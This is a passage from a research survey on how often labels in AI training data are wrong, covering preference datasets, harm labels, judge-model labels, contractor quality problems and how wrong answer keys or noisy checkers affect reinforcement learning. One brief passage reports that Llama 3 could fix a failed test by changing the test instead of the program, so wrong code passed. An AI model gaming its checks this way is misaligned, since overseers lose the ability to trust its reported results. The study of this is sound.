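That conclusion is compatible with an error rate far below 25%. Reversing the label of a near tie does little harm, so a minority of real corrections among many ties could still improve the model. Ties alone can produce the whole 25%. If every label on a clear pair is right, but half the pairs are exact ties that raters labeled at random, a reward model that has not memorized the data would contradict about half of the ties, or a quarter of all the labels.

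The method also misses any error that the reward model has learned from the labels, and the reward model in Land and Bikel's audit seems to have learned such errors.

The reversed labels also have little independent support. GPT-4o agreed with only 74.7% of them on HH-RLHF and 78.8% on TL;DR. The match between the two 25% figures is weak confirmation too, because both came from training a model on the human labels and counting the labels the model disagreed with.

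### Errors that a judge model confirmed

Song and colleagues had a judge model examine individual labels. Judging every pair in the training data would have taken 160,800 calls to a large model, so they first narrowed down which pairs to judge.

In the first stage, a program matched each pair in the dataset with its neighbors, the 15 pairs with the most similar requests. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model then estimated the probability of the pair's recorded label, first with no example and then with each neighbor and its label as an example. The average change in log-probability, compared with the neighbors' scores, shows how well the label fits similar cases.

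Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most extreme scores (5.3% of the data). At the low end, similar pairs had made the label much less probable. At the high end, the label had started out so improbable that examples could only raise its probability. A filter that used only the starting probability would have missed over 99% of the low-end errors that the judge later confirmed.

In the second stage, Gemini 3.1 Pro examined each flagged pair alongside the neighbor that had counted most against it. It was instructed to report an error only if at least one of the two labels was objectively wrong, and not to report matters of taste. This criterion excludes near ties, while the methods behind the 25% estimates do not exclude them.

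The counts can be confusing because one comparison covers two pairs, and several comparisons can share a neighbor:

| Step | Count |
|---|---|
| Pairs in the training data | 160,800 |
| Pairs with a valid format | 160,490 |
| Pairs flagged in the first stage | 8,500 |
| Comparisons with a verdict (the judge declined 15) | 8,485 |
| Comparisons with at least one error | 3,516 |
| Distinct faulty pairs | 3,873 |
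| Faulty pairs with a valid format | 3,869 |

The judge found one pair at fault in 3,016 of the 3,516 comparisons and both pairs at fault in the other 500. That makes 4,016 verdicts against 3,873 different pairs. Of the 3,869 pairs with a valid format, 2,890 are inverted. The remaining 979 come from the comparisons in which the judge found both pairs at fault. Song and colleagues treated these as having two faulty answers and deleted 974 of them. They kept the other five under a rule that protects rare requests from deletion.

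The 2,890 inverted pairs and 974 deleted pairs together make up 2.4% of the valid data. Inverted pairs alone make up 1.8%, though this may be a slight underestimate. The judge's instructions allowed it to flag both pairs when both labels were wrong, so some of the 979 could also be inverted.

The 2.4% is better read as a lower bound, because the judge examined few of the pairs. When Song and colleagues gave it randomly sampled pairs, each with its most contradictory neighbor, it identified the sampled pair as the one in error in 15.8% of 1,837 comparisons. At that rate, about 25,000 pairs in the training data would fail the same check, and the published search found roughly 15% of them. Most of the gap between 2.4% and 25% therefore comes from the number of pairs the judge examined.

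The judge's reliability is a separate problem. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated Gemini's work on the smaller test portion of HH-RLHF. The three judges reported errors in 25–38% of 448 comparisons, and any two of them agreed on 60–68%, compared with the 53–57% expected by chance at those error rates. All three confirmed only 38 of the 191 errors that Gemini had confirmed in the test data. If the same fraction held in the training data, the 2.4% would shrink to about 0.5%.

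Other evidence suggests that most of the labels confirmed as errors were at least unusual. Even after training on the full dataset, including these labels, the Qwen model ranked the recorded answer higher in only 41% of confirmed errors, compared with 71% of clean pairs.

Song and colleagues also retrained the model from scratch on four versions of the data. They tested each resulting model on the original test labels and on 142 test pairs whose labels they had corrected.

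| Training data | Pairs changed | Accuracy, original test labels | Accuracy, 142 corrected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 68.45% | 69.0% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 3,830 | 68.76% | 71.8% |
| Inverted pairs reversed, other errors deleted | 3,864 | 68.96% | 70.4% |
| Flagged pairs deleted without using the judge | 8,344 | 68.79% | 72.5% |

The improvements are small, as expected from a change to so few labels. On the 142 corrected pairs, the best and worst results differ by five pairs. A repeat with five training runs on each version of the data, all continuing from the same partly trained model, gave firmer evidence. On those pairs, every model trained on the repaired data beat every model trained on the original data, by 3.6 points on average. The gain on the whole corrected test set was only 0.15 points.

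Deleting all the flagged pairs worked about as well as acting on the judge's verdicts, although the judge had cleared more than half of those pairs. The retraining results therefore support the first stage of the search but provide little evidence about whether each verdict was right.

Simply counting how often models disagree with the labels gives a much higher figure than any of these estimates. Song and colleagues asked three models to choose the better answer, and the models contradicted between 35% and 39% of all the test labels.

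The same two-stage search found errors in HelpSteer2, where people rated single answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Song and colleagues looked for top-rated answers that resembled poorly rated ones. The judge found an inconsistent rating in 18 of 70 flagged comparisons and 4 of 70 unflagged ones. These counts measure the precision of the search, not the error rate of HelpSteer2. One top-rated answer listed studies that the researchers could not verify, and another gave the wrong dates for every Thursday in a 2024 calendar.

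### Labels for harm

Some safety datasets label each text as harmful or harmless instead of ranking two answers. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) audited 11 sets of these labels, seven for online comments and four for conversations with a model.

The method assumes that texts with similar content belong to the same true class, so it attributes different labels on close neighbors to errors. If each label has the same chance e of being wrong, two neighbors have matching labels with probability (1 − e)² + e². For example, if neighbors match 82% of the time, e is 10%. The full method also compares groups of three neighbors, which lets it estimate separate error rates for harmful texts labelled harmless and harmless texts labelled harmful.

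The algorithm flagged an average of 6.16% of the labels as wrong. For the conversations, the rates were 15.11% for Anthropic's harmless data, 12.36% for a related set of attempts to provoke a model, and 6.96% for BeaverTails and 4.46% for PKU-SafeRLHF, both from a group at Peking University. For the online comments, the rates ranged from 2.22% to 5.74%.

People did not verify all these detections, and the method's assumption that similar examples should have the same label is unreliable for conversations. A refusal to help with hacking and an answer that explains it can share most of their words. If their labels differ, both may be correct, but the method would count the difference as evidence of error.

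Some errors are clear. In BeaverTails, a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books, the model answers that this cannot be done legally, and the label is "unsafe". In Anthropic's data, a conversation labelled "harmless" contains instructions for drugging someone at a bar. That conversation may still have been the less harmful of the two that raters compared, in which case they ranked the pair correctly and only the label is wrong.

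Chehbouni and colleagues read a random 10% of the preferred answers in the harmless part of HH-RLHF, about 4,200 conversations, and sorted them into three groups. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model refused or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

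These percentages describe only the preferred answers. The auditors did not check whether the rejected answers were worse, so the 43.7% is how often a developer would be wrong to read "less harmful" as "harmless", not the rate of inverted pairs.

PKU-SafeRLHF has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify every answer in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF. They counted a pair as usable only if the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe.

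| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected answer safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Preferred answer unsafe and rejected answer safe (calculated) | About 0.3% | About 1.8% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF the label means "safer", so the preferred answer can be unsafe without any error by the rater. In one pair, the user wants to hide a license plate to steal gas, and the preferred answer suggests putting the plate in the trunk. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al.) describes separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, along with a safety label for each answer, which give developers the information they need to avoid this problem.

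The last row of the table is calculated from the others. The filter dropped 84.0% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, and the two reasons for dropping a pair add up to 84.3%, so only about 0.3% had both faults. In those pairs, the label clearly marks the less safe answer. The calculation can't detect pairs in which both answers are unsafe and the label marks the worse one, which could also occur. Even so, the 82.2% is almost entirely a mismatch of purpose.

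The 87.2% figure for HH-RLHF calls for the same caution. Most of that dataset consists of ordinary requests for help, where both answers are usually safe and the raters chose the more helpful one. These pairs can't teach a model to refuse, but their labels may still be correct. The large share of ordinary requests also helps explain why only 6.6% of the preferred answers were unsafe, while Chehbouni and colleagues found 43.7% harmful in the harmlessness subset alone.

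GPT-4o-mini also tends to miss harm. Kumar and colleagues had two people label 200 answers from other models without seeing its labels. They found harm in 13 of the 100 answers it had called safe, and disagreed with it on only one of the 100 it had called unsafe. If it made errors in the same pattern on the preference data, the 82.2% is more likely to be too low than too high.

The figures of 4.46% and 82.2% from two audits of PKU-SafeRLHF don't conflict, because the audits measured different things. Zhu and colleagues checked whether an answer's own safety label was correct, while Kumar and colleagues checked whether the preferred answer in a pair was safe.

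When developers build preference pairs from labels on single answers, most label errors produce pairs that are really ties. Suppose a developer pairs each answer labelled safe with one labelled unsafe, and each label has a 7% chance of being wrong, roughly the rate Zhu and colleagues report for BeaverTails. About 13% of the pairs would have one wrong label, so both answers would really be safe or both unsafe. Only about 0.5% would have two wrong labels and be reversed.

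Human verdicts on harm also depend on which annotators a dataset's makers keep. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators who had answered least consistently, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This figure measures how stable the labels are and is not an error rate.

### Labels from judge models

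Many newer preference datasets use a judge model in place of human raters. In UltraFeedback, one of the best known, GPT-4 rated four answers to each of about 64,000 requests. It scored each answer on four qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness, and wrote a critique with an overall score out of 10.

In late 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, noticed answers in the UltraFeedback dataset with a harsh critique and an overall score of 10. The dataset's makers later corrected the scores. The fault was serious because a popular version of UltraFeedback took the answer with the highest overall score as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. If a terrible answer had a mistaken 10 and the others had 6, 7 and 8, the terrible answer became the preferred one. Argilla's own version avoided the faulty overall scores by using the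 average of the four separate ratings instead.

This was an error in recording the scores, so checking GPT-4's judgment would not have prevented it. Auditing that judgment requires people to label the same pairs without seeing GPT-4's choices.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) describes a small human check of model votes on pairs of corrections to ungrammatical text. The researchers collected three model votes on each pair and kept only the pairs with a unanimous vote. Four people then judged 50 of the kept pairs and 50 on which the vote had split two to one.

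| Model votes | Pairs | People reached a consensus | Consensus matched the model label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 (kept) | 50 | 31 (62.0%) | 24 of 31 (77.4%) |
| 2–1 (discarded) | 50 | 19 (38.0%) | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

People agreed on a label for 31 of the 50 kept pairs, and their label contradicted the model's in 22.6% of those 31. Because the sample is so small, the margin of error is about 15 points. People reached no consensus on the other 19 pairs, many of which are probably near ties. Counting all 19 as errors would raise the error rate to 52%, and counting them all as correct would lower it to 14%.

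Unanimous model votes identified clearer pairs, but far from reliably. Where there was a human consensus, more than half of the discarded labels also matched it.

Xu and colleagues also compared human and model labels, by replacing all the human labels in HH-RLHF and TL;DR with GPT-4o's. On both datasets, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels did no better than the one trained on the original labels, whatever errors those contained.

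### The estimates compared

In the table, "mismatch" marks a figure that reflects how a developer wants to use the data, not how often the labels are wrong.

| Dataset | Source | Method | Criterion | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Fujisawa and colleagues | Robust training objective | Label improbable under the trained model | About 25% |
| HH-RLHF | Xu and colleagues | Reward model trained on the same labels | Rejected answer scores higher | 25% |
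| TL;DR summaries | Xu and colleagues | As above | As above | 20% |
| HH-RLHF | Song and colleagues | Judge model, mainly on the 5.3% of pairs flagged | Label objectively wrong, or both answers faulty | At least 2.4%, if the judge is right |
| HH-RLHF | Song and colleagues | Same judge, 1,837 random comparisons | As above | 15.8% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | Zhu and colleagues | Comparison with similar texts | Harm label judged wrong | 15.1% |
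| Anthropic red-team data | Zhu and colleagues | As above | As above | 12.4% |
| BeaverTails | Zhu and colleagues | As above | As above | 7.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zhu and colleagues | As above | As above | 4.5% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | Chehbouni and colleagues | Hand check of about 4,200 conversations | Preferred answer harmful | 43.7% (mismatch) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Kumar and colleagues | Judge model on 43,452 pairs | Preferred answer unsafe | 82.2% (mismatch) |
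| PKU-SafeRLHF | Calculated from Kumar and colleagues | As above | Preferred answer unsafe and rejected answer safe | About 0.3% |
| Grammar corrections labelled by models | *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* | Four people, 50 pairs with unanimous model votes | Human consensus contradicts the label | 7 of 31 (22.6%) |

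## What is known about the data companies train on

Almost all the audits have covered public datasets. The companies that make the leading models keep most of their post-training data private, so outsiders depend on what they disclose. Developers have described their checks at length, but nobody has published an error rate for the post-training data used in the current Claude, GPT or Gemini models.

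### What developers have disclosed

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early figure for how often OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another when labeling data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test to write sample answers and rank four to nine model answers per request. They agreed 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A second group, who had not taken the test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

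These agreement rates are compatible with very different error rates. If every pair had one right label and the contractors made independent mistakes equally often, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 16% of the labels were wrong. If the contractors differed only over matters of taste, none would be wrong. Neither calculation includes mistakes the contractors shared.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company filtered its preference and instruction-tuning data. For the preference data, annotators chose between two answers and rated how much better their choice was on a four-step scale. Meta trained only on pairs from the top two steps, which removed many near ties. For instruction tuning, it scored each item with a reward model and with Llama 3 itself. The two scores often disagreed, and Meta kept items that either model scored highly. This finds more of the good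 items but also keeps bad ones that either model overrated.

Meta's most relevant figure is that about 20% of model-written programs were wrong at first and the model then corrected them. This is the share of programs fixed during production, not the share still wrong at the end, and Meta acknowledges that its checks do not guarantee that the finished programs are correct.

The public documentation for Tülu 3 gives a figure closer to an error rate. Lambert and colleagues generated more than 66,000 extra preference pairs whose requests included checkable conditions, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. A program found that the preferred answer met the conditions in only about 26,000 pairs, so roughly 60% of the preferred answers broke at least one. The label on a failing pair can still be right if the other answer was worse.

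Adding the verified pairs raised the score on a test of such conditions by only one point and slightly lowered the average across all tests. The final training data therefore included 65,530 unverified pairs of the same kind. If the preferred answers in these pairs fail at the same rate, about 40,000 of them break a condition, and the affected pairs make up 11% of all the Tülu 3 preference pairs.

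Newer technical reports describe more data-cleaning steps but give few error counts. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which used over 18 million training samples, NVIDIA removed malformed tool calls and repetitive reasoning. Its internal audits also found that some of the models used to generate the data occasionally promoted nationalistic narratives, so it filtered out phrases such as "our values". It did not report a rate for any of these faults. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA dropped reasoning answers shorter than 5,000 tokens, a rule that filters by length regardless of whether the answer is correct.

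*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the model's gains to better synthetic data and training environments, but the only quality controls it describes are filtering, deduplication and difficulty calibration. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of such disclosures, calls Meta's statement for Llama 4 vague. In it, Meta mentioned classifiers that help it select "high-quality prompts and responses".

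Two reports on smaller projects give figures. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) describes a pool of 200,000 checkable tasks, from which the developers selected 53,000 for one training stage and 8,000 of medium difficulty for another. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for advanced science and mathematics, reports that the developers noticed wrong answer keys in their data and had another model solve the questions. That model's first solution matched the key on about 80% of the questions, and at least one of four further attempts matched on another 8%.

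| Report | What it gives | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 72.6% agreement between contractors | Agreement rate |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | About 20% of programs wrong at first, then corrected | Repair rate for one part |
| Lambert and colleagues | About 60% of preferred answers broke a condition | Error rate for one part, by one criterion |
| Lambert and colleagues | 0.7–11.3% of five datasets removed for overlap with benchmarks | Discard rate |
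| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Filtering steps | Procedure only |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Filtering and grading steps | Procedure only |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Names of the steps | Procedure only |
| *NebulaExp-8B* | 73.5% and 96% of the pool not selected | Discard rate |
| *Aryabhata 2* | About 12% of keys unmatched after five attempts | Share unconfirmed |

### What each step of a pipeline can catch

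Most of these developers follow a similar sequence. They collect tasks, sample several answers to each, run automatic checks, have a judge model grade what those checks cannot, and sometimes have people inspect a small sample.

Managers of data collection can catch careless workers by mixing in tasks with known answers and by measuring how often workers agree. But *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preference data often have no true label to test against. Measuring agreement also can't reveal a misunderstanding that all the workers share. Material copied from other sources, sometimes including benchmarks, brings in its own errors. *Olmo 3* reports finding complete validation and test sets inside existing training collections and removing the overlap to keep test scores meaningful. A developer who missed the overlap would also train on any errors in those benchmarks' answer keys.

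Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per request and used a reward model to select the best. This removes occasional mistakes, but it cannot help when every answer contains the same mistake or when the request itself is faulty.

Having a model answer a question several times can also test the answer key, but accepting the key if any attempt matches it is lenient. On a question with four options, a model guessing at random would match the key at least once in four attempts 68% of the time, whether or not the key was right. The 12% left over for Aryabhata 2 may include hard questions that the model got wrong, so it is not the key's error rate.

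Many developers also drop tasks that a model never solves. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) shows that this filter can miss most of the training data affected by faulty tests. In training runs on SWE-Gym, a public set of coding tasks, 482 of the 2,365 groups of attempts that influenced the model came from tasks whose tests reject correct work. The model sometimes solved the tasks in 461 of those 482 groups, so the filter would have kept them.

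Automatic checks catch crashes, broken formats and wrong final values, but miss errors the tests don't cover. In the same study, judge models from two families assessed 300 randomly selected code changes that had passed the tests during training. They classified 87 (29.0%) as wrong and agreed that 97 were correct, leaving 116 undecided. The true share of wrong changes could therefore be well above 29%.

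The check is weaker still when one model writes both the program and its tests. Llama 3 could respond to a failed test by changing either one, so a wrong program could pass because its test was also wrong. Checks also reject good work, as *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found in mathematics data.

Some checkers do much better. For *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), two people judged 200 pieces of work without seeing the checker's verdicts. The checker had wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two. With about 100 cases of each kind, both measured error rates are about 2%, but each true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The researchers created the test cases themselves, and naturally occurring mistakes may be harder to detect.

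A judge model can catch unhelpful or irrelevant answers that a programmed check would miss. It will pass a false statement that it mistakes for a true one, and the scoring method can still favor an answer that the judge rated low for truthfulness. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and the answer with the highest average became the preferred one. An answer with three 5s and a 2 for truthfulness would average 4.25 and beat one with four 4s.

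Strict judging can also discard useful data. When Meta kept only code answers with full marks, benchmark scores fell because the filter had removed too many of the hard requests. Meta then had answers to the hardest requests revised until the judge approved them. This restored the difficult material, but any mistake the judge could not detect would have remained.

A human spot check can estimate how many errors remain. For *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, three models voted on which of two actions was better, and people agreed with the result in 96 of 100 sampled cases. The 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate is about 1% to 10%. A spot check also leaves any errors in the unsampled items uncorrected.

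Suppose a developer collects 10,000 tasks, of which 1,000 have wrong answer keys. Automatic checks pass 90% of the sound tasks and 20% of the faulty ones, so they discard 17% of the total. Of the 8,300 tasks that remain, 200 (2.4%) still have wrong keys. If someone then reads 100 of the remaining tasks at random, there is about a 9% chance that none of them has a wrong key.

### Failures among contractors and crowd workers

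Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers of human-made training data, has faced several reports of poor work. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes *Inc.* magazine's investigation of a program that was supposed to have experts train Google's models. According to internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. A former manager recalled that nobody verified the degrees that clients required, and that 800 spammers once joined a single team.

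Scale AI replied that the story contained many inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before data reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, since the documents show what workers submitted and Scale AI's reply concerns what it delivered. Neither gives the share of bad items in the data Google received.

TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets, first reported by *Business Insider*, in which Scale AI labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating" and listed people it had banned by mistake. Scale AI said it was investigating the exposure of the files. The spreadsheets show that the company was trying to identify bad workers, but a worker's label does not establish whether any particular item they submitted was correct.

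Screening also fails if one person passes it and another does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents online groups where people buy and sell accounts for AI-training platforms, including Scale AI's Outlier. Even genuine workers may lack the time to check facts. Contractors at Appen and Accenture who reviewed answers from Google's Bard told Bloomberg that the work was frantic and paid as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

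Researchers have directly measured how many people hired to write text themselves use language models to do it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize scientific abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and the style of the summaries that 33–46% of the workers had used a model.

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran a follow-up on Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers. They collected summaries from 168 people and estimated that about a third used a language model. They then divided another 720 people among nine versions of the task. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% used a model. Asking people directly not to use one, and showing the text as an image to prevent copying, cut this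 to 15.9%. Only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of use admitted it, so self-reports would have missed most of it.

A summary written by a model may still be correct. In the Prolific study, model-written summaries kept more of the essential keywords than human ones (40.1% against 31.2%), but they were also more similar to one another. The harm is greater in preference data, where a developer pays for human judgment and may receive a model's instead. The study's figures date from July 2023 and concern a task that models do easily, so they are weak evidence of how often today's expert contractors delegate their work to models.

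### Whether public error rates apply to private data

The best private data probably has fewer errors than the worst public sets. GPT-3 wrote the Self-Instruct data, which has a 46% error rate, and current models make far fewer simple mistakes. Companies can also pay specialists. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes five training datasets from the data contractor Surge AI, with expert-written requests, hidden tests and detailed grading criteria. Training on them raised the model's scores on all 12 main benchmarks, although one of the gains could be due to chance.

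As with the s1 data, such gains do not mean that errors were rare. Experts wrote Surge AI's own benchmark, GDP.pdf, and it still contained errors. An audit by AI agents judged 49 of its grading criteria broken and led to 27 more being regraded with clearer instructions. With the corrections, the trained model's score on the 100 tasks rose from 24.2% to 31.0%. The agents worked from two models' answers, so they could have missed faults that those answers did not expose.

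Errors also remained in 42% of FrontierMath problems after expert review, as did faults in at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Training data are rarely reviewed this closely. One person spending two minutes reading each of Nemotron 3 Nano's 18 million samples would need 600,000 hours, or about 300 years of full-time work.

The error rates in these benchmarks may still be higher than those in typical training data, because benchmarks tend to contain harder questions. They are a closer match for reinforcement learning data, because companies also remove tasks that a model solves easily.

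Outsiders also cannot inspect private data. Argilla found the faulty scores in UltraFeedback because anyone could open the dataset. Lambert and colleagues later used a similar averaging method for Tülu 3. Outsiders can now inspect the collection of post-training datasets that NVIDIA released with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). If a similar fault occurred in a closed dataset, the company's own staff or contractors would have to notice it.

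Public audits show which faults to expect in private data and how those faults get past the usual checks, but not whether a particular company's error rate is 1% or 20%. A company could estimate its rate by having experts check a few hundred random items against a stated criterion, and publish the result without releasing its data.

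## What the errors cost a trained model

In experiments, naturally occurring errors lowered the trained model's accuracy by between almost zero and about 12 percentage points. The error rate explains only part of that range. Scattered errors mostly weaken what a model learns from the rest of the data, but when errors follow a pattern, the model can learn that pattern too.

### Why random errors partly cancel

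In RLVR, the model usually writes a group of attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the checker should give 1 to a right attempt and 0 to a wrong one, but reverses its verdict at random with probability e. A right attempt then earns 1 − e on average and a wrong one earns e, so the gap between them is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

The average reward for right attempts exceeds that for wrong attempts by 0.8 at an error rate of 10% and by 0.4 at 30%, so training still moves the model in the right direction, only more slowly. At 50% the rewards don't distinguish right attempts from wrong ones, and above 50% wrong attempts get higher rewards on average.

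Real checkers rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use a more general factor:

J = 1 − (share of wrong attempts accepted) − (share of right attempts rejected)

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.9. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.5.

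According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, random errors slow learning but don't change its end result, as long as J is above zero. But developers stop training at some point, so slower learning can leave them with a worse model. In one of the coding experiments, models trained with error-free rewards scored 20.8. With J at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

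Systematic errors do not average out. Suppose every reference query about lap times in BIRD sorted them as text, as one of the faulty queries does. Training would then always reward a model for sorting the times as text, but not always for sorting them correctly. Adding more questions of the same kind would reinforce the mistake.

### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

Two papers from 2025 seemed to show that RLVR hardly needs correct answer keys. Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained only on wrong answers scored within 5 points of one trained on clean data when both were tested on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and their model's score on the same benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the reversals.

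In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang re-examined the first result. Shao and colleagues had taken their wrong answers from a model's failed attempts, and a hand check of 20 had already shown that some were right. Zhu and Kang therefore had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. A program compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and GPT-5 looked for matches the program had missed because of wording or notation. Zhu and Kang checked GPT-5's verdicts by hand and revised its instructions until a fresh sample of 100 contained no mistakes, which puts its error rate below about 3%.

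This process removed 16.4% of the "wrong" answers and left 12,769 problems. Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Compared with the same model trained on correct keys, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting a final answer in a box, so it had learned nothing useful from the wrong keys beyond the format. Training on random answers did more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its scores before training.

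Mixtures of right and wrong keys are closer to real datasets. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were wrong. That first drop could be chance on its own, but the steady trend makes it likely that 10% wrong keys do reduce accuracy slightly.

The wrong keys were easy to learn because they were the model's own mistakes. The model received about two and a half times as much reward on them as on correct keys, and its answers became less varied. On AIME they also became shorter, averaging 932 tokens instead of 1,343. Given several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer than the untrained model. Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training methods on data with half the keys wrong, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on clean data.

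To test the effect of accidental human errors, researchers drew 600 random questions from BIRD's training set. One proposed a correction for each faulty item and a second checked it. They corrected 372 of the 600, an error rate of 62%, plus or minus about four points. They then trained five open models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. The models trained on the originals scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower.

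This is the most direct measurement of how much natural errors reduce accuracy. If the loss grew in proportion to the error rate, every ten points of error would have lowered accuracy by one or two points, much like the synthetic result. The test questions came from Arcwise's corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev, in which Jin and colleagues later found more faults. Those faults could have made the measured loss too large or too small. The size of the loss may also be specific to databases, where annotators repeat the same misreading of a table across many questions.

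### Random flips and wrong keys

The studies that found RLVR robust to errors mostly used a milder kind of error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. The model's score stayed within one point of the score from error-free training with up to 20% of groups reversed, and within about two points at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a moderate loss is possible.

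The reversals were drawn afresh each time a problem came up. A problem that came up ten times would get misleading rewards about twice and correct ones about eight times, so the correct ones would outweigh the misleading ones. A wrong answer key in a dataset produces the same error all ten times, so only other problems can counteract it.

Even random errors do more harm when they strike single attempts. Reversing 10% of attempts individually lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 90.0 to 86.4, though Plesner and colleagues ran that test only twice. A likely reason lies in how the usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns rewards into training signals:

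signal for an attempt = (its reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

When all eight attempts in a group are right, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. This is still true if errors reverse all eight rewards. But if an error reverses only one, that right attempt looks far worse than the other seven, and training makes the model less likely to repeat it.

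The damage from a wrong answer key also depends on whether the model ever produces the wrong answer in the key. If it never does, every attempt earns zero and the problem is wasted. If it sometimes does, training rewards the mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases using Qwen3-4B-Base and 800 problems. The table gives the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8 before training.

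| Keys that were wrong | Wrong keys the model never produces | Wrong keys from the model's own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

At an error rate of 10%, wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes lower its score by about six points more than wrong keys it would never give as answers. A key garbled by scanning software probably belongs in the first column, with the answers the model would never give. A key that records a common slip, such as counting one item too many, is closer to the second. But the second column is close to a worst case, because Yang and colleagues kept replacing the keys with wrong answers from the model's latest attempts, whereas an ordinary dataset's keys stay fixed during training.

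They also found a partial remedy. Early in training, the right answer often became more common even on problems with wrong keys, because the model was learning from those with correct keys. They replaced a key with the model's most frequent answer once that answer had stayed the same over time and was becoming more common. With half the keys wrong, this raised the average from 36.1 to 44.9 in the first case and from 35.5 to 41.9 in the second. The methods that failed for Zhu and Kang left the wrong keys in place.

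Results also vary by model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the keys replaced by the model's most frequent wrong answer, but Llama models declined once half were wrong. These results are hard to reconcile fully with Zhu and Kang's steady losses. The difference may arise partly because a model can keep most of its improvement over its starting point and still score lower than one trained on clean keys.

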